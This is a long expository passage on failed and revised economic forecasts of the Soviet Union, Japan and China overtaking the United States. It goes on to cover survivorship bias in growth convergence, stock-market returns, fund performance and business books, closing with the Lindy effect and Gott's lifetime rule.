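Campbell McConnell's rival textbook did even worse. It put Soviet output at half of America's in 1963 and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. The 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half. If the Soviet economy had grown at twice the American rate, 6 percent a year against 3, it would have been about 9 percent larger than the American one by 1990.

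Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found this combination of faster growth and an unchanging ratio in American textbooks from 1960 to 1980. The two claims cannot both hold for long. An author who compared a new edition with an old one would have noticed that the predicted catch-up had not happened.

Textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner avoided the mistake. Both men were to the left of Samuelson, but they described the Soviet economy more tentatively and in more institutional detail. Levy and Peart therefore blame the method more than the writers' politics. Samuelson and McConnell relied on the production possibilities frontier, a curve that shows the most "guns" an economy can produce for each quantity of "butter". Anyone who places the Soviet Union on the curve assumes that its planners waste nothing. The main remaining difference between the Soviet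 Union and the United States is then how much each invests, and the one that invests more should grow faster.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts this explanation in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* (Bet On It). He thinks left-wing sympathies mattered more, and points out that the comparison includes no strongly right-wing authors. Levy and Peart compare only five textbooks, too few to separate the influence of method from that of politics.

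The 1989 edition of Samuelson's economics textbook, published two years before the Soviet Union broke up, still called the country proof that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

### One growth gap, many dates

The trend that alarmed Americans in 1960 lasted only a short time. The table uses US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) figures collected in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014). The last column shows how long the Soviet Union, starting at half of American output, would have needed to catch up if each period's gap in growth rates had lasted.

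| Period | Soviet growth | American growth | Gap | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 99 |
| 1956–60 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 22 |
| 1961–65 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | about 350 |
| 1966–70 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1971–75 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 99 |
| 1976–80 | 1.9 | 4.4 | −2.5 | never |

(Growth is in percent a year. The Soviet figures are the CIA's 1990 estimates and the American ones come from its 1982 report, whose last period ends in 1979.)

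The gap between Soviet and American growth rates was wide in the late 1950s largely because America was growing slowly. It almost vanished in the early 1960s, when American growth doubled and Soviet growth fell only slightly.

In 1961 nobody had these figures. The CIA's 1967 estimates put Soviet growth at 6.8 percent in the early 1950s and 6.4 percent in the late 1950s. At those rates, the gap between Soviet and American growth averaged about 3.4 percentage points over the decade, and simple extrapolation would have put the Soviet Union ahead in about 1981. Samuelson gave a more cautious range of dates.

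### Growth from more inputs and growth from productivity

Economists who studied the Soviet Union closely had another reason to expect a slowdown. Output can grow because a country uses more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of those it has. Growth accounting separates the two. A common version is:

growth of output = growth of productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

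Here α is capital's share of national income, often about a third. Productivity growth is what remains after subtracting the other two terms, so it includes any errors in the data.

Growth that comes only from adding capital runs into diminishing returns. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994) gives an example in which each worker starts with 10,000 dollars of equipment and produces 10,000 dollars of goods a year. The country invests a fifth of its output, and new equipment earns a 40 percent return. In the first year, the country adds 2,000 dollars of equipment per worker, which raises output per worker by 800 dollars, or 8 percent.

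By the time equipment per worker has doubled to 20,000 dollars, output per worker has reached only about 14,000. The country still invests a fifth of that, or 2,800 dollars. But the most useful machines are already in place, so new equipment might now earn 30 percent, which adds 840 dollars to output and brings growth down to 6 percent.

Soviet planners had moved millions of people from farms to factories, brought women into paid work and put a growing share of output into new buildings and equipment. Krugman reports that economists found these changes explained almost all Soviet growth. A country cannot keep moving people from farms to factories once most farm workers have left.

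Planners can offset diminishing returns for a while by investing more. The Harvard economist Abram Bergson, the leading American scholar of the Soviet economy, came to see why this could not last. If a country's capital is worth twice its yearly output, it must invest 16 percent of output, on top of replacing worn-out machines, to make capital grow by 8 percent a year. If capital keeps growing faster than output, it will eventually be worth three times output, and the same 8 percent growth will take 24 percent of output, leaving a smaller share for consumption.

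Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world for a country with its levels of investment and education. They didn't think heavy investment alone explained the decline, because Japan and South Korea had also grown by piling up capital. They argued instead that Soviet firms found it unusually hard to replace workers with machines. A second lathe is of little use to a factory with one machinist, so the return on new capital fell quickly.

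The statistical basis for that explanation is weaker than it first seemed. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the calculations and showed that correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) but said a modified model still supported their conclusion.

Soviet productivity growth was originally estimated to have held roughly steady from 1950 to 1987. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, estimates that it was 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, then fell every decade until it was negative in the 1980s. If Popov is right, Soviet growth in the 1950s did not come from added inputs alone, and an economist doing growth accounting in 1961 might have found the record encouraging.

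### The dispute over the CIA's estimates

After the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of misleading presidents for decades. He said the agency had estimated the Soviet economy at about three times its real size and had described it as growing fast enough to eventually overtake America's.

Criticism of the CIA's warnings about Soviet growth is fair for the late 1950s. In 1959 its director, Allen Dulles, warned that the gap with the United States would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year. John F. Kennedy made the race a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet Communist Party went further in 1961, adopting the goal of passing America in production per person by the end of the decade. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's. From that level, the Soviet economy would have had to grow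 about 8 percentage points a year faster than the American economy to match its total output in ten years.

But in January 1964 the CIA changed its mind and announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. One expert wrote that the change had come suddenly. Bad harvests explained much of the fall, and growth recovered somewhat, but by 1966 Bergson called the Soviet slowdown a very familiar fact. Newspapers also covered it, and the *New York Times* ran the headline "U.S. Increasing Lead over Soviet" in January 1965. A textbook author could easily have found this evidence long before 1980.

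The agency first blamed the slowdown in growth on military spending, which a government can reverse. Its later figures contradicted this explanation, showing that the military's share of output fell from about 13 percent in the mid-1950s to about 9 percent in 1960–61, just before growth slowed. By the late 1960s most Western specialists attributed the slowdown to more basic problems in the economic system.

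Moynihan's other charge, about the size of the Soviet economy, is harder to settle. Trachtenberg accepts that the CIA may have overestimated Soviet output, but argues that an economy a third as large as the agency estimated could not have supported the Soviet military. Angus Maddison, a leading authority on historical income statistics, judged in 1998 that the agency's growth estimates were the best available. The starting size affects when the Soviet Union would have caught up. If its economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than America's, it would have taken 23 years starting from half of America's output, or 60 years starting from a sixth.

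### Was the forecast reasonable in 1961?

The economist Brad DeLong has defended the textbook authors, in an argument quoted in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong grants that planned economies are inefficient, but says the theory of the time gave no strong reason to expect the Soviet Union to fall further behind in technology and organisation. A dictatorship could hold down consumption and invest the rest. It would then have so much more capital than America that its economy would eventually be larger, even though it used the capital less well. Bryan Caplan objects that much of what the Soviet government called investment was waste, and that economists should have expected markets to innovate faster.

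The defence also depends on extra capital raising output a great deal. In the standard growth model, with a capital share of a third, doubling the share of output that a country invests raises its output by only 41 percent in the long run. That would lift an economy from 50 to 71 percent of American output. To double its output this way, a country would have to invest four times as large a share. Soviet investment was already about 23 percent of output in the late 1950s, so it would have had to rise to about 92 percent. The Soviet economy may still have had room to grow at its existing rate of investment, so overtaking was possible, but not through extra investment alone.

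Popov's work gives the defence better support. In the 1950s, Soviet growth resembled Japan's in its mix of inputs and productivity. Japan then grew even faster in the 1960s, by 10.0 percent a year in the first half and 12.2 percent in the second. An economist in 1961 could not be certain which country would slow first. Samuelson's first forecast was therefore a defensible scenario, although its range should have been much wider than 1984 to 1997. This defence does not apply to the 1980 edition, which came after fifteen years of public evidence that the gap was not closing.

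### Japan as Number One

For a time, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States, which the Soviet Union had not done. Krugman worked out what a forecaster would have expected in 1973. Japan's income per person was 55 percent of America's, and over the previous decade it had grown by 7.7 percent a year against America's 2.7. If these trends had continued, Japan would have passed America in income per person by 1985. Its total output, only 27 percent of America's in 1973, would have passed America's by 1998.

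Instead, growth in Japanese income per person fell to 3 percent a year between 1973 and 1992. By 1992, Japan's income per person was 83 percent of America's, and its total output was 42 percent. If the slower trends continued, Japan would overtake America in income per person in 2002 and in total output in 2047. Krugman thought even those dates were too early, and he was right about the first, because Japan's long stagnation had already begun.

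People most associate these expectations with *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America*, which the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel published in 1979. The book was mainly about institutions. Vogel argued that Japan had dealt with the problems of a modern industrial society, such as crime, schooling and relations between firms and workers, better than any other country, and he wanted Americans to learn from it. That argument could be right even if Japan never overtook anyone, and Japan still has little crime and good schools. But the institutions Vogel admired largely remained in place while growth stopped, which is a warning to forecasters who rely on causes.

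Growth accounting would not have given a clear warning either. Krugman wrote that Japan, unlike the Soviet Union, had grown through rising efficiency as well as investment. He directed his criticism at the smaller Asian economies, especially Singapore, where the employed share of the population had risen from 27 to 51 percent and investment from 11 to over 40 percent of output. Neither could rise as much again, so he expected growth to slow. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Not-So-Miraculous 'Asian Miracle'* summarises the replies, including a World Bank calculation that a third of growth in the successful Asian economies came from productivity. Singapore's growth did slow, but only after it had become one of the richest countries in the world. Growth accounting can indicate that growth will slow, but not when, or how rich the country will be by then.

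Overtaking is no easier to forecast when economies are close in size. 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's October forecasts, gives Japan's output in 2026 as 4.34 trillion dollars, Britain's as 4.27 trillion and India's as 4.06 trillion. The IMF expects Britain and India to pass Japan in 2027. It had earlier expected India to do so in 2025, which did not happen, and Britain to do so only in 2029. A small move in the yen can change the order of economies this close.

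### Fukuyama's end of history

In the summer of 1989 "The End of History?", an essay by Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist then working at the US State Department, made a larger claim than any of these. It suggested that liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government". Fukuyama's claim was about ideas. He argued that fascism and communism had lost their appeal, and he saw no other ideology that could win followers across the world. Many readers took this as a forecast that every country would soon be democratic, but he wrote that liberal democracy's victory was still incomplete in practice and expected nationalist and religious conflicts to go on.

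His 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, gave two reasons: modern science favours countries with open, industrial economies, and only democracy gives people the recognition as equals that they want. He later revised parts of the argument. In 1999 he conceded that history could not end while science continued, because biotechnology might change human nature itself. *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) gave much more weight to state competence and argued that established democracies, including the United States, can decay. He has not given up the central claim, and in 2022 he argued that Russia's war in Ukraine and China's handling of the pandemic showed again how badly autocracies can go wrong.

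The number of democracies rose steeply for about fifteen years after the essay appeared, but the trend has since reversed. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates every country's political system, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

These figures would refute the forecast that many readers thought Fukuyama had made. They are weaker evidence against what he wrote, since a country can lose its democracy to a strongman who still holds elections and offers no rival theory of government. But his version is very hard to test, because it has no date and any setback can count as temporary. It would look doubtful if a country with another system, most obviously China, became richer and stronger than the democracies and other countries chose to copy its system.

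### The moving date for China

Forecasts of when China will become the world's largest economy usually compare total output at market exchange rates. For years forecasters moved the date earlier. Investment Week's *Can China overtake the US as world's leading economy?* reports that Jim O'Neill of Goldman Sachs thought it could happen by 2027. In late 2020 the London consultancy Cebr brought its date forward by five years, to 2028 (World Economic Forum, 2021). China had controlled the pandemic better than America, and Cebr expected China's economy to grow by 5.7 percent a year until 2025 and 4.5 percent a year until 2030. It expected American growth of 1.9 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 1.6 percent after that (Fortune, 2021). Another consultancy, Oxford Economics, moved its date from 2030 to 2029 for the same reason.

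Forecasters then pushed back the date when they expected China's GDP to surpass that of the US. Cebr later gave 2036. Goldman Sachs forecast around 2035, according to Ji's *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected*. Bloomberg Economics forecast the mid-2040s and thought China's lead might be small and brief.

The bank Wells Fargo has moved its forecast furthest. In January 2024 it changed the year it expected China to become the largest economy from 2032 to 2042, citing a weak recovery from the pandemic and a weaker Chinese currency (FXStreet, 2024). Its February 2026 analysis, published by Action Forex as *China's Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again*, gives 2049 because of a shrinking and ageing population, falling prices and rising debt.

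The newest projection, from a group called BRICS+ Thinking, is similar. Anadolu's *World's largest economies* reports that it has China overtaking America by 2050 with an output of 46.9 trillion dollars. Statement, citing IMF figures from April 2026, puts this year's output at about 32 trillion dollars for America and about 21 trillion for China. For China to be ahead at 46.9 trillion in 2050, American output, measured in the same way, would have to grow by less than 1.6 percent a year.

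The same IMF figures show why the dates vary so much. In June 2026 the OECD expected growth of 4.5 percent in China and 2.0 percent in the United States, according to Jiji Press' *OECD Lowers 2026 Global Economic Growth to 2.8 Pct*. A lasting gap of 2.5 points would bring China level in 17 years, in 2043. But these are growth rates after inflation, and a comparison in current dollars also depends on prices and the exchange rate:

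gap = difference in real growth + difference in inflation + yearly rise of the yuan against the dollar

If Chinese inflation stays 2 points below American inflation, the growth gap shrinks to half a point and China needs 84 years to catch up. If the yuan also rises by 1 percent a year, as Wells Fargo assumes, China needs 28 years. Wells Fargo's own model was similarly sensitive. Its date moved from 2049 to 2038 when it used the exchange rates traders were already agreeing on for future currency deals. When it extended the IMF's forecasts, which hold the exchange rate roughly steady, China never overtook the United States.

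Even near-term growth forecasts keep changing. Between September and December, the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9 to 3.2 percent, as Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports. If the gap between Chinese and American growth rates changed permanently by the same 0.3 percentage points, the 2043 date would move by about two years.

### By another measure, China has already overtaken

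A haircut or a flat costs much less in China than in America, so converting Chinese output at the market exchange rate understates how much the country produces. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing both countries' output at common prices. By this measure, China has been the world's largest economy since 2016, according to *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025).

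At least one forecast correctly predicted when China's economy would overtake that of the US. GlobalCapital's *China to overtake US as top economy by 2016* covers the OECD's 2012 long-run projections, whose growth rates for the years to 2030 now look much too high. The success was partly luck, because the statistics were later revised. In April 2014 a new international survey of prices raised the estimated purchasing power of China's currency by 20 percent, although China was producing no more than before. ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) explains that the revision meant China could take first place by the end of that year, about five years ahead of the IMF's earlier predictions. With the 2021 prices that the OECD now uses, the date is 2016 again.

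Krugman's 1994 article was similarly lucky. It used a World Bank estimate that China's economy was 40 percent as large as America's, and suggested that growth of 7 percent a year was more realistic than 10. At 7 percent, China would overtake America in about 2015 if the American economy grew at 2.5 percent. China grew faster than 7 percent for most of that time, but it overtook no earlier because, by today's statistics, it had started further behind than the World Bank thought.

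Whether it is better to compare economies at purchasing power parity (PPP) or at market exchange rates depends on the question. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026) prefers PPP, which makes China's economy a third larger than America's, and notes that a currency can rise or fall by 10 percent in a year without a similar change in the country's output. The World Economic Forum's *How will we really know when China overtakes the US?* (2014) argues that PPP is a poor guide to an economy's size or power in the world. A government that buys oil or foreign aircraft, or lends abroad, does so at market exchange rates. PPP is the better measure of how much a country produces and how well its people live. A forecast that "China will overtake America" is ambiguous unless it names the measure, because it has already come true at PPP but may never come true at market exchange rates.

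China may not keep its PPP lead permanently. In the OECD's 2025 scenarios, India passes it in the mid-2060s. The World Inequality Lab puts the date around 2060, according to Outlook Business. The OECD's previous scenarios, from 2023, ended in 2060 with China still well ahead. Hofman (2026), in *China as number 3?*, attributes the change mostly to new United Nations projections, in which China's population falls to about 650 million by 2100. In the 2025 scenarios, America drops to third place in the 2040s and draws level with China again in the 2070s.

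### Changing the date, the data or the model

The forecasters who revised their dates did not all do the same thing.

| Forecast | Dates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson: Soviet Union passes America | 1984–97, then 2002–12 | The date |
| Cebr: China, market rates | 2033, 2028, then 2036 | Expected growth |
| Wells Fargo: China, market rates | 2032, 2042, then 2049 | Expected growth, population and debt; in 2024 also the currency |
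| IMF: China, PPP | About 2019, then 2014 | Price data |
| OECD: end of China's PPP lead | After 2060, then the mid-2060s | Population data and the model |

Samuelson's revision was the least useful, because it still had the Soviet economy catching up and changed only the date. Wells Fargo published its old date beside the new one and explained the difference. The OECD did more, describing the changes to its model in two annexes. It now assumes that technology advances by 1 percent a year, down from 1.5 percent before 2019, and that any unexplained lead or lag in a country's productivity growth halves about every six years, which builds in some regression to the mean. But Guillemette also writes that the scenarios "should not be treated as predictions", which is a fair warning about their purpose but makes it hard to say what would show them to be wrong.

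Forecasters who acknowledge a miss can still miss again. Wells Fargo has moved its forecast date for the overtaking later twice, first by ten years and then by about seven. If a forecaster expects the next revision to go the same way, the current date isn't their best guess, and they should revise it now. Two revisions are too few to prove a bias. Several forecasters revising together adds little evidence, because they were all responding to the same property slump and weak currency.

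Such a forecast can be checked before its date arrives. Samuelson's dates implied that Soviet output would gain on American output by 1.9 to 2.9 percent a year. The CIA put Soviet output at 48 percent of American output in 1961, so it should have reached between 56 and 60 percent by 1969. In 1970 the agency estimated that the 1969 figure was 51 percent. At that pace the Soviet Union would have drawn level in about 2058. Cebr's date of 2028 failed the same check sooner. China's output at market exchange rates was about three-quarters of America's in 2021, and that share had to keep rising, but by 2026 it had fallen to about two-thirds.

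## How selecting survivors makes past success look more informative

Forecasters wrote about the Soviet Union, Japan and China overtaking America because those economies had already been growing fast. When people judge how long success lasts from cases they picked for being successful, or from only the cases that survived, they usually overestimate how well past success predicts future success. This error is called survivorship bias. It can also hide how booming economies tend to fall back towards average growth, because the worst falls may be missing from the data.

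### A thousand funds with no skill

Suppose 1,000 investment funds choose shares at random, so each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 500 will beat it in the first year, 250 in both of the first two years, and 31 in each of the first five years. Those 31 can truthfully advertise five winning years in a row. Any one fund had only a 3 percent chance of doing this, so luck looks unlikely to anyone who doesn't know that 1,000 funds started. In the sixth year, about half of the 31 will trail the market.

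The error is harder to spot when losing funds close and drop out of the database. Suppose 500 of the funds take big risks, and each year either beat the market by 20 percentage points or trail it by 20. The other 500 are cautious and beat or trail it by 2 points. Any fund that trails by 20 points closes. After two years, 125 risky funds are left, all of which beat the market in both years.

Of the 250 risky funds that won by 20 points in the first year, half did so again in the second, and half lost by 20 points and closed. Their average lead in the second year was therefore zero. An analyst who studies only the funds that still exist will find that every fund that won by 20 points in the first year did so again in the second, so success appears to repeat perfectly. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross described this effect in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992).

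### Countries that are rich today

The best-known example in the study of economic growth is a claim about convergence. *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (Baumol 1986) used figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison had compiled for 16 industrial countries. In 1870 output per hour of work was about eight times as high in Australia, the most productive of them, as in Japan, the least productive. By 1979 the United States led, but it was only about twice as productive as Japan. Across the 16 countries, productivity in 1870 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in later growth, and the countries that started out least productive grew fastest.

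The result seemed to mean that an industrial country's starting point almost determined its growth for the next century, whatever its policies. Baumol suggested that industrial countries copy one another's inventions so quickly that good policy in one helps all the others.

But Maddison had deliberately studied countries that had become rich, so any country on his list that was poor in 1870 must have grown fast. De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, therefore chose countries by their income in 1870. The cutoff was the income of Finland, the second-poorest of Maddison's 16. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, for a total of 22.

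Argentina, Chile and New Zealand, three of the added countries, were among the ten that received the most British and French investment per person before the First World War, so investors at the time expected them to do well. These additions were not chosen to spoil the result. Argentina had a higher income per person than Norway in 1913, but by 1979 Norway's was about twice as high as Argentina's.

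| | Maddison's 16 countries | De Long's 22 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a country's 1870 income lead left in 1979 | 4 percent | 43 percent |
| Spread of incomes in 1979 (1870 = 1) | 0.35 | 1.06 |

(The first row comes from a regression on the incomes in De Long's appendix. Both rows use logarithms of income per person.)

In the original sample, a country's lead in 1870 had almost vanished by 1979. When the other seven countries were included and Japan was left out, nearly half of that lead remained, and incomes were slightly further apart in 1979 than in 1870.

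Even 43 percent may be too low, because errors in old statistics can look like convergence. If historians overestimate a country's income in 1870, they will underestimate its growth since then. De Long thought it reasonable to assume that these errors were as large as the variation in growth the regression left unexplained. On that assumption, income in 1870 had no relation to later growth, so countries that were ahead kept their lead on average.

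The correction also depends on a few countries. Without Australia, whose income in 1870 may have been overestimated by as much as a third, the spread of incomes would have grown by 31 percent instead of 6. Adding Japan back moves the result about as far in the other direction, towards convergence.

Baumol had anticipated the objection in a footnote. Among the countries that were richest in 1950 or in 1960, the poorer ones still caught up, though less strongly than in a sample chosen by later success. Across 72 countries from 1950 to 1980, there was no convergence. According to De Long, Baumol accepted the basic criticism but showed with Edward Wolff that a small enough group of the richest countries did converge, as did European countries after 1950. Dowrick and De Long later took a similar view, that convergence happens in some places and periods, such as the rich countries after the Second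 World War. Selecting countries by their later success had made a pattern that held for some decades look like a rule for a whole century.

### Stock markets that closed

American shares have done so well for so long that many investors consider shares safe for anyone who can wait thirty years. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compared 39 markets and found that American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, faster than in any other country. The median for the others was 0.8 percent. Without dividends, $1,000 would have grown to about $23,500 at the American rate and about $1,800 at the median rate.

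Nobody in 1900 could have been sure which country would do best. The United States then had 15 percent of the world's stock market value, close to Germany's 13 percent and well below Britain's 25 percent. By 2020 the American share was 54.5 percent, according to Morningstar (2020).

Some markets disappeared altogether, and historians have to decide how much their investors lost. An early version of the research, which NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises, gave a return of 5.35 percent a year for a world index of surviving markets. Including the failed markets, and assuming that their investors lost half their money, brought the return down to 4.74 percent. Over the 74 years from 1921 to 1995, an investor in the survivors' index would have ended up with about one and a half times as much as an investor in the index that included the failed markets.

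That difference is much smaller than the gap between America and the median country. Most of the error in relying on American returns therefore comes from choosing the winning country rather than from markets missing from the data.

The assumed loss is also disputed. In the published version, Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a loss of 75 percent when a market closed for good. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue that it should be 100 percent, since shareholders in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost all their property rights. They would also count some temporary closures as total losses, such as the one in France in 1940, because many owners lost their civil rights as well as their shares. A total loss is an upper limit for France, since other owners there kept something.

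Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, estimated how often long-term investors lose money. They collected about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure. To avoid choosing countries by how they turned out, they classified countries as developed using only measures that people could plausibly have known at the time. They then resampled the historical returns to build many artificial thirty-year periods.

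In a broad sample of stock markets, an investor had an estimated 12.1 percent chance of losing money after inflation over thirty years. The estimate from American data alone was 1.2 percent. In the broad sample, a dollar grew to more than $23.30 in the best 5 percent of cases and shrank to less than 47 cents in the worst 5 percent. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its investors lost 21 percent after inflation over the next thirty years. Based on American data alone, the estimated chance of a result that bad was 0.5 percent.

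A follow-up by the same three economists, *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021), uses data on 38 countries from 1890 to 2019. It puts the chance of losing money on domestic shares over thirty years slightly higher, at 13 percent. The chance was 27 percent for government bonds and 37 percent for short-term government debt, so although shares were risky, the assets that people usually consider safer lost money more often. Their 2024 paper, *Beyond the Status Quo*, again uses 39 countries and recommends that American savers hold about two-thirds of their money in foreign shares, to protect them if American shares do as badly as Japanese shares did.

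These figures don't prove that America was merely lucky, because its laws, size or safety from invasion may have given it better prospects all along. Dzemski, Farago and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions*, tested for such a difference using returns for 21 countries from 1900 to 2020. They estimated that the median thirty-year gain after inflation was 597 percent in America and 307 percent worldwide. But the 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped, running from 192 to 1,566 percent for America and from 104 to 709 percent worldwide.

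The ranges are so wide because 120 years contain only four separate thirty-year periods. Monthly data hardly help, because average growth depends only on the starting and ending prices. Dzemski and colleagues did find a significant difference for the worst 5 percent of outcomes, where America did better than the world. The difference was no longer significant once they allowed for having tested 21 countries, though they warn that such a strict test can miss real differences.

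The 21 countries in their sample all have returns from 1900 to 2020, so the sample leaves out markets that vanished, such as Russia's. Critics had already raised this problem with the return histories it draws on, as CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* recounts. The compilers of those histories have since added more markets.

### Funds and companies with good records

Mark Carhart dealt with missing funds in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) by collecting data on 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one-third that had closed by the end. The tenth of funds with the best returns in one year beat the worst tenth by about 8 percentage points over the next year, which looks like strong evidence of skill.

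Carhart traced 4.6 of the 8 points to the kinds of shares the funds held. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for some months, and the winning funds happened to own more of them. Differences in fees explained another 0.7 points and trading costs 1 point. Most of the rest came from the worst funds, which did worse than their costs would suggest. A bad record was therefore a better guide to future performance than a good one, partly because a fund that charges high fees this year will probably charge them next year.

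More recent American results also show little sign of lasting skill. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, only 4.5 percent of large-company funds that were in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. If the rankings were random, 6.25 percent would have done so. The shortfall may itself be chance. In 2025, 79 percent of large-company funds did worse than the S&P 500 index. (The publisher earns money from index funds, which compete with these managers, but the figures are easy to check.)

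Poorly performing funds still tend to disappear. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Measuring the Managers* (2026) notes that in almost every category, the worst-performing quarter of funds over five years had the highest share of mergers and closures afterward. Averaging the past returns of funds on sale today will therefore overestimate what past investors earned.

European funds did better. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 16 percent of the share funds that ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there for all five years, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. Some managers may be skilled, but funds that own similar shares do well or badly together, so if one type of share does well for five years, many funds can have a winning streak at once.

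Business writers often make the same mistake with companies. In *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman drew lessons from 43 American companies with excellent records. Two years later, *BusinessWeek* reported that at least 14 of them were in trouble. The investment analyst Michelle Clayman tracked the shares of 29 of the companies from 1981 to 1985, along with those of 39 companies that scored worst on the book's financial measures. The excellent companies beat the market by about 1 percentage point a year and the poor ones by about 12. Investors had probably expected both groups to keep performing as they had, so they paid too much for shares in the excellent companies and too little for shares in the poor ones.

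Jim Collins was more careful in *Good to Great* (2001), comparing his companies with rivals in the same industries that had not done as well. But he still chose his companies by their results. Out of 1,435 large companies, he picked 11 whose shares had done no better than average for fifteen years and then returned at least three times as much as the market over the next fifteen.

Luck alone can produce that pattern. Suppose each company's shares match the market on average but randomly differ from it, typically by 25 percentage points in any one year. About 5 percent of companies, or about 75 out of 1,435, would triple the market's return over fifteen years. About 50 of them would also have had an ordinary fifteen years beforehand. Collins ended up with fewer because he also applied other tests, such as ruling out companies whose whole industry had boomed.

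Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found in 2008 that only one of the 11 companies had continued to beat the market by Collins's standard. That same year, the government took control of one of the others, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, and another, the electronics chain Circuit City, went bankrupt. The management habits that Collins admired may still be good, but a list of past winners is weak evidence that they are.

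### What survival does tell us

A record of success is some evidence of skill, even though luck can also produce one. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 funds are skilled and have a 70 percent chance of beating the market each year. After five years, about 8 skilled funds and 30 unskilled ones will have beaten the market every year. Such a streak raises the chance that a fund is skilled from 5 to 22 percent. But a fund with a streak has only a 54 percent chance of beating the market the next year, compared with 51 percent for a fund picked at random.

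Survival can be much better evidence about further survival. Suppose half of all new companies are fragile, with a 20 percent chance of failing each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. At first the average chance of failure is 11 percent. After ten years most of the fragile companies have failed, so 88 percent of the survivors are sturdy and the average chance of failure is about 4 percent. No company has become safer, but a company's age now helps to show which kind it is.

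A stronger claim, known as the Lindy effect, is that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. The name comes from a New York restaurant where comedians used to discuss how long a career in show business would last. Nassim Taleb, who made the idea popular, applies it to things that don't wear out physically, such as books and ideas. It holds exactly if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution:

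chance of lasting beyond age t = (t₀ ÷ t)^α

Here t₀ is the shortest possible lifetime, and α sets how quickly the chance of survival falls with age. At age t, the chance of ending in any one year is roughly α ÷ t, so it falls with age, and the expected remaining life is t ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1. When α is 2, a book that has been in print for 50 years will stay in print for another 50 on average, and one in print for 200 years will stay in print for another 200.

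The effect occurs only if the risk falls with age. If the risk is the same every year, old and new things have the same expected time left. If it rises with age, as it does for people and cars, old things have less time left than new ones.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar rule without assuming anything about what causes things to end. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit had come at no special time, so there was a 50 percent chance that it was in the middle half of the wall's life. If so, those eight years were between a quarter and three quarters of the wall's total life, and it would stand for another 2.7 to 24 years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

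Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993. His paper also gave a 95 percent confidence range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its past duration to 39 times that duration. For the wall in 1969, the range was about ten weeks to 312 years. Under the rule, everything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again, as in the Pareto formula when α is 1.

Gott's argument assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment and knows nothing else about how long such things last. A wedding guest who applied the rule an hour after the ceremony would break the first assumption and give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next hour. The physicist Carlton Caves challenged the second assumption by offering to bet Gott that each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, would not live to twice its age. Gott did not take the bets. By his rule each one was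 even, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would want Caves's side.

Forecasters who ask about a national boom usually break both assumptions. They tend to notice a boom only once it is impressive, and they have earlier booms to compare it with. Pritchett and Summers counted only booms that lasted at least eight years. If Gott's rule held from that age, half of their 28 booms would have lasted sixteen years or more. The median length was nine years, although a few booms were still under way when the data ended.

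A country can also last a long time without doing well. Portugal is almost nine centuries old, but in 1979 it was the second-poorest of the 22 countries in De Long's sample.

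## Do technology trends continue?

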